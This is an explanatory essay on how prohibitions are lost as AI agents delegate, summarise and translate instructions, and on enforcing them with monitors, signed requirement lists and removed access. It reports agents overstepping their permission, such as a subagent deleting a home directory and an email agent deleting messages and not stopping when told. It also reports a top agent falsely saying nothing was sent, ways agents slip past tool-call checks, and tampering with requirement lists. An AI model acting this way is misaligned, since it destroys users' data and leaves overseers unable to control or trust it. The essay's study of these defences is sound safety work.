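Suppose a hospital lets agents run all its deliveries, and an administrator tells the top agent that no robot may ever enter the ward. The top agent doesn't drive any robots, so its own obedience to the ban doesn't keep them out. The agents that do drive them are three briefs further down the chain of delegation, and the ban may not have reached them.

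The administrator may not find out, either, because reports also pass through the hierarchy. In one run by Xu and colleagues, the user wanted a nurse to review a child's immunisation record before anyone sent it to a school. The top agent stated this requirement correctly in its brief, but a supervisor below it passed on an empty message. Two workers inferred the rest of the task, and both sent the record. The top agent then told the user, "Nothing has been sent to Maplewood Elementary".

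When agents delegate through several layers, questioning the top agent is a poor way to check whether a ban was followed. It can quote the ban, show that its own briefs contain it and sincerely report that everyone complied, even if the ban was lost further down. The check has to include the instructions the lowest agents received and what they did.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, connect this problem to research on human organisations, where subordinates have a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they carry out without thinking. If every agent in a long chain has a wide zone, small misunderstandings can pass down the whole chain, with each agent acting as an "unthinking router". They suggest building agents that question ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them. That could help when a ban has been softened to "try to keep out of the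 ward", but it wouldn't help much when the ban has been omitted, because "take the sample to the lab and come back" isn't ambiguous.

In July 2026, according to Xu and colleagues, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up a single project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI attributed this to an agent with access to the whole file system, which the user's request had not authorised. Xu and colleagues don't include the subagent's brief, so it is unclear whether the brief left out the limit to one folder or the subagent knew about the limit and ignored it.

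### Reasons to worry less

How often a prohibition is lost varies widely between models. In the handoff tests by Sun and colleagues, without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 deactivated the constraint in 2.9% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70.4%. None of those GPT-5.4 runs led to a forbidden action. Choosing the right model to write the briefs could therefore prevent most losses, but a builder has to test for this directly, because neither a model's general ability nor more reasoning reliably predicts it. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 deactivated the constraint in 17.6% of runs, and its rate of forbidden actions also rose to 17.6%.

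A subagent might also infer the ban, which could be why the all-Sol teams did so little harm. A careful worker asked to draft a payment batch can guess that it shouldn't pay anyone yet. The mixed team shows that weaker workers can't be trusted to do this. Being a subordinate may also make a model less careful. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave models 49 harmful tasks, such as cyberattacks. GPT-5 fully carried out 22.5% of them when it received them directly, but 61.2% when it worked under a more permissive managing agent. Those tasks are harmful in themselves and don't involve losing a user's ban, but the results show that a model's caution can depend on its role.

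Many prohibitions can't be inferred from the task. An instruction to carry a sample to the lab doesn't suggest that a hospital ward is off limits. An administrator might have banned entry because of an infection that no agent has heard of. People often state a prohibition because it isn't obvious, and a subagent is least likely to guess those prohibitions.

The strongest practical objection is that long briefs cost money and distract the subagent. Copying the whole conversation to 155 agents would defeat much of the purpose of delegating and could spread private information to agents that don't need it. But the ban "Never enter the ward" is only four words, so 155 copies come to 620 words. An ordinary program can add the ban to each brief, as it can for subtasks. When Claude Code runs without a live user, it has an option to append a fixed text to the standing instructions of every subagent,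 including subagents of subagents, except for forks, which reuse the instructions of the conversation they copied.

Adding the text works best for a few general bans. An organisation with hundreds of rules would have to choose which ones each agent needs, and a model making that choice could omit a necessary one. Adding the text also doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey the ban, since agents in the Gemini teams broke a restriction they had received.

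### Summaries that an agent writes for itself

A single agent doing the whole job needs no briefs, but on a long job it writes something similar for itself. When its conversation becomes too long, the software replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox (Goldman, 2026). According to a post by Yue quoted by Willison (2026), the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It began deleting emails and did not stop when told to, so Yue had to run to the computer. Goldman reported that it deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context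 Compaction*, recreated the situation with an open model. It deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction and in none before, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. In wider tests, the compaction methods they tried kept only about 17% of such constraints on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found smaller losses in 44 real coding sessions, but the summaries dropped 36.8% of the limits on what to leave alone and only 6.2% of the requirements for what to build. In a remedy similar to the one for briefs, Wang and colleagues had a small model collect constraints from the user's messages in a separate list, which the software attached to every summary. The list kept more than 90% of them.

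## Enforcing a prohibition outside the plan and the brief

A builder doesn't have to trust every plan, brief and summary to carry the ban. Something outside them can keep it in force:

| Measure | For the errand | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | A program checks each move and blocks any move into the ward | Its formula contains the ban, and it sees every move |
| Itemised list | "Never enter the ward" travels with the task as a separate entry, and a program checks the agents' decision against it | Somebody recorded the ban correctly at the start |
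| Removed access | The ward door doesn't open for the robot | The job never needs the ward, and there is no other way in |

### A monitor with two states

To enforce G ¬ward, a monitor has to remember only whether the robot has already been in the ward. Two states are enough for that:

| Current state | The next place is not the ward | The next place is the ward |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | broken |
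| broken | broken | broken |

The monitor starts in "safe" and cannot return to it from "broken". If the monitor only watched the robot follow the four-step route (dock, ward, lab, ward, dock), it would switch to "broken" at the first step, when the robot was already in the ward. To prevent the violation, it has to check each move before the robot makes it.

Suppose the plan omits the ban, so the planner tries the four-step route and goes the other way whenever the monitor refuses a move:

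| Robot is at | Proposed move | Monitor's next state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| dock | ward | broken | blocked |
| dock | hall | safe | allowed |
| hall | lobby | safe | allowed |
| lobby | lab | safe | allowed |
| lab | ward | broken | blocked |
| lab | lobby | safe | allowed |
| lobby | hall | safe | allowed |
| hall | dock | safe | allowed |

The robot makes the permitted six-step trip, although its plan doesn't mention the ward. The same would happen if a brief had omitted the ban, as long as the monitor covered the subagent's moves.

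Other prohibitions need more states. "Stay out of the ward after you have been to the lab" needs three, and a limit of two visits needs four: no visits, one visit, two visits, and limit exceeded. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a program to turn each formula into such a machine, which blocks the first action that would make the formula impossible to satisfy.

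Blocking at the last moment is enough for a robot that can stay where it is. A drone flying fast towards the ward door may be unable to stop, so its monitor has to block an earlier move. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for software agents. Its monitor treats each run as a game against the environment, so it also blocks actions that would make a later violation unavoidable.

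### A monitor enforces the translator's mistakes

Here is what happens if the translator damages the formula before anyone builds the monitor:

| Formula | What the monitor blocks | Resulting trip |
|---|---|---|
| F(lab ∧ F dock) ∧ G ¬ward | Every move into the ward | 6 steps, around the ward |
| F(lab ∧ F dock) | Nothing | 4 steps, through the ward twice |
| F(lab ∧ F dock) ∧ (¬ward U lab) | Moves into the ward before the lab | 5 steps, through the ward on the way home |
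| F(lab ∧ F dock) ∧ F ward | Nothing | 4 steps, through the ward twice |

A monitor built from F(lab ∧ F dock) never blocks a move, because whatever the robot has done so far, it can still go to the lab and then to the dock. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built their own monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* and acknowledge that if a policy omits a condition, "runtime enforcement cannot recover the missing intent".

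Yang and colleagues measured how much this matters in 2024. The planner is now old (GPT-4 on household tasks, with one to five constraints each), but the comparison between unverified and verified formulas is still useful:

| | Room tasks: safe | Room tasks: successful | Object tasks: safe | Object tasks: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner told the constraints in words | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
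| Monitor with unverified formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Monitor with formulas that experts had verified | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

When the monitor blocked an action, GPT-4 received an explanation and chose again. Having experts reword the constraints instead of adding a monitor barely helped, with safety at 54% and 62%.

The monitor in the middle row blocked every action that broke its formula, so the remaining violations almost certainly came from formulas that didn't match the constraints. Yang and colleagues also blame mistranslation for the fall in success. For example, a formula that wrongly bans the hall can leave the robot with no permitted route. The perfect scores in the bottom row required experts who could read LTL and a simulator that reported where everything was.

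They then tried a real four-legged robot on two tasks with up to ten constraints. The robot stayed safe in 34% of runs when the planner had the constraints only in words, and in 100% with a monitor and verified formulas. With more than five constraints, the words-only runs were never safe. The trial was small, with two runs of each task at each setting, and they assumed that the verified formulas were correct and that nothing on the robot would fail.

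Newer models also break rules in their prompts. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested customer-service agents on rules such as confirming a user's identity before opening an order. Adding a monitor raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, and both agents completed slightly more tasks. If the monitor's rules match the written policy, its design guarantees 100% compliance, so the result is not evidence that a translator would get those rules right.

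Anand and colleagues tested the translation step, in which their system automatically turns a written company manual into formulas. In one experiment, they kept the agent (Qwen3) and the type of monitor the same and changed only the model that translated the manual. The agent got all three runs right on 64% of tasks with Claude Opus 5 as the translator, 68% with GPT-5.5, and 34% with either Claude Sonnet or Qwen3.8. A run counted as right only if the agent both finished the task and followed the manual, so some of the failures may come from rules that were too strict.

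People who write guardrails by hand also leave some rules out. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a test policy of 88 rules. An earlier team had written guardrails for only 23 of them, so a monitor running those guardrails would let an agent break any of the other 65.

### What a monitor has to see

According to Palumbo and colleagues, a monitor with the right formula still works only if it intercepts every relevant action before the action takes effect and the facts it receives are true. If the robot's location system reports "hall" while the robot is in the ward, a monitor enforcing G ¬ward blocks nothing.

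For software agents, the facts often come from text, which another language model may have to read. In one group of tasks, Anand and colleagues found that the Qwen3 agent got all three runs right 80% of the time when GPT-4.1 read the text, compared with 2% to 7% when the reader was one of five open models with no special training for it. In a group of retail tasks, the choice of reader made little difference.

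A bare refusal can also leave the agent stuck. Anand and colleagues describe a request for a business-class ticket that the company's manual didn't allow. An older rule-based monitor blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in five of those runs the agent never booked a flight. Their monitor proposes a permitted action, in this case the same flight in economy. For the errand, "Blocked: never enter the ward. Go through the hall" would be better than "Move refused".

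### A signed list of requirements

An itemised list keeps the user's requirements separate from the text that agents write for one another. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a list in November 2026 on invented office requests, such as granting access or scheduling payments. Each request mixed two mandatory requirements with preferences and background sentences. A managing agent read the request, two workers each proposed part of the answer, and a fourth agent combined their proposals into a decision.

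The list works like this:

1. The managing agent copies each requirement word for word and adds a condition that a program can test. For the errand, an entry might pair the quote "never enter the ward" with the condition `ward_visits = 0`.
2. Ordinary code discards entries whose quote isn't in the request or whose condition it can't read.
3. The code signs the list with a key that no model sees. Any later change to the list makes the signature invalid.
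4. The code checks the signature when the list arrives. If it is invalid, the run stops.
5. Before the decision takes effect, the code tests it against every condition. The agent gets one chance to correct a decision that fails, and after that the system refuses to act.

The table shows how often the system went ahead with a decision that broke a requirement. All the agents used Qwen3-8B, a small model.

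| | Structured brief, no check | Unsigned list, checked | Signed list, checked | Signed list with perfect entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 0% |
| Someone changes a requirement on the way | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0% | 0% |
| A false message tells a worker that the user revised it | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 0% |
| A false message tells the last agent that it is optional | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% |

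Averaged over the three attacks, the signed list cut unsafe decisions from 69.4% to 9.0%. The signature mattered only when someone changed a requirement in transit, because without it the program checked the decision against the forged requirement. In the other cases, the improvement came from checking the decision in code.

The system became safer mostly by refusing to act rather than by making more correct decisions. Without an attack, it decided correctly in 43.8% of runs with either the structured brief or the signed list, but with the list it refused to act in 39.6% of runs.

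#### Why a signature can't restore a missing requirement

In runs without an attack, the managing agent recorded the most important requirement correctly in only 80.9% of its lists. When the researchers supplied a perfect list, there were no unsafe decisions, so all the remaining risk came from the recording step.

Suppose the managing agent records "take the sample to the lab" and "return to the dock" but not the ban. The code signs those two entries, every later signature check succeeds, and a trip through the ward satisfies both entries. The signature proves only that nobody has changed the list since the code signed it, so checking it can't reveal that the list omits something the user said.

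An attacker can exploit this by acting before the code signs. Chen and colleagues added one line to the request, such as one withdrawing a requirement. Unsafe decisions with the signed list rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. The list was already wrong in all of these unsafe decisions.

They also designed a check that runs before signing and refuses to sign if a word such as "must", "only" or "never" in the request has no matching entry, much like the clause-by-clause checklist for formulas. The researchers applied it to the recorded runs along with some other checks. Together, the checks blocked every unsafe decision that followed the added line, but they also refused 45.8% of ordinary requests for Qwen3-8B, and 11.1% and 22.2% for the other two models. Some of those refusals were justified, because the decision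 would have been unsafe. The researchers call the result a best case, since they took some of the words the check looks for from the attacks.

More careful models may gain little from the signed list unless somebody tampers with it. Without an attack, gpt-oss-20b made unsafe decisions in 2.8% of runs with a structured brief and 11.1% with the signed list, partly because the program enforced entries that the model had recorded wrongly. Chen and colleagues didn't test any leading commercial model.

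To enforce "never enter the ward", a builder would also have to change the last step. The requirements in these tests concern settings that appear in the final decision, but the robot ends at the dock whether or not it crossed the ward. The program therefore has to check the planned route before departure or pass the prohibition to a monitor that checks each move.

### Removing the means to break the ban

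Some prohibitions can be enforced without a formula. If the hospital's door system never opens the ward for a robot, the ban on entering holds for every robot that depends on those doors, including one whose brief never mentioned it. Similarly, an agent without a fax tool can't fax a letter it was only supposed to draft.

Removing access also removes permitted uses. To enforce "Stay out of the ward unless a nurse is there", the door must sometimes open, and whatever decides when to open it is again a monitor. Palumbo and colleagues make the same objection to blocking all external email, which stops an agent from leaking data but also from sending the messages it is supposed to send.

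The removal has to cover subtasks as well. In Sinha (2026), in *AnovaX*, a desktop voice assistant, a program checks every plan against a list of eleven permitted tools. It repeats the check whenever the planner splits off a subtask, so the subtask can't gain a tool. The list does include typing text and pressing keys, though, and on most computers that is enough to delete a file without a "delete" tool. (The program also rejects plans that contain certain words. Sinha doesn't measure how well any of this works.)

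The main weakness of restrictions on tools is that agents can get around them indirectly. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 38 rules from real software projects. For each rule, they prepared three runs that broke it, one each through a direct command, a script and an innocent-looking file. Three systems that checked tool calls detected 34% to 40% of the violations. ActPlane, which enforces rules inside the operating system, detected 77.2%, because it also monitors what a script does after the agent starts it.

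ActPlane also applies a rule to every program that the agent starts. A subagent running under ActPlane can add restrictions for itself but can't remove those it inherited, so the ban doesn't have to be in its brief.

But a language model wrote these rules from the projects' instructions, and it made translation errors of its own. Some rules were too narrow and missed violations. The model revised those rules once, using the missed violations as feedback, and detection rose to 94.7%. Other rules were too broad and caused most of the 18 false alarms in 76 permitted runs. Even a correct rule can have gaps, because a rule that names one program doesn't stop another from doing the same thing.

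Such rules also can't enforce many instructions. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 instructions from 64 projects, and the operating system could enforce 607 of them, or about 45%. Most of the rest depended on a file's contents, and some concerned only how the agent should reason or write.

### Matching measures to losses

A builder can combine these measures, but they protect against each other's failures only if they don't depend on the same reading of the user's instruction. If a model misreads the instruction and both the formula and the list come from that reading, neither will contain the ban. It is safer to produce each one separately, starting from the user's original words.

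A "yes" in this table assumes that the measure itself contains the correct ban, covers every agent, and checks the route as well as the result.

| Loss | Monitor | Itemised list | Removed access | What else can catch or prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formula omits the ban | No | Yes, if recorded separately | Yes | Matching each clause of the sentence to the formula |
| The formula weakens or reverses the ban | Only the part that is left | Yes, if recorded separately | Yes | Asking a solver for an allowed trace through the ward |
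| The plan leaves the ban out of a subtask | Yes | Yes | Yes | A program that attaches the ban to every subtask |
| A brief or summary omits or softens the ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | A program that adds the ban's exact words |
| An agent receives the ban and breaks it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Testing the agent on tasks where the shortest route breaks the ban |
| Someone changes the ban on the way | Yes, if they can't change the formula | Only if signed | Yes | Comparing it with the user's original request |
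| The list never recorded the ban | Yes, if the formula has it | No | Yes | Searching the request for words such as "never" |
| The agent uses a route that nobody checks | No | No | Only if the removal covers that route | Rules enforced in the operating system |
| The user never stated the ban | No | No | Only if somebody had already removed the access | Standing rules added to every task |
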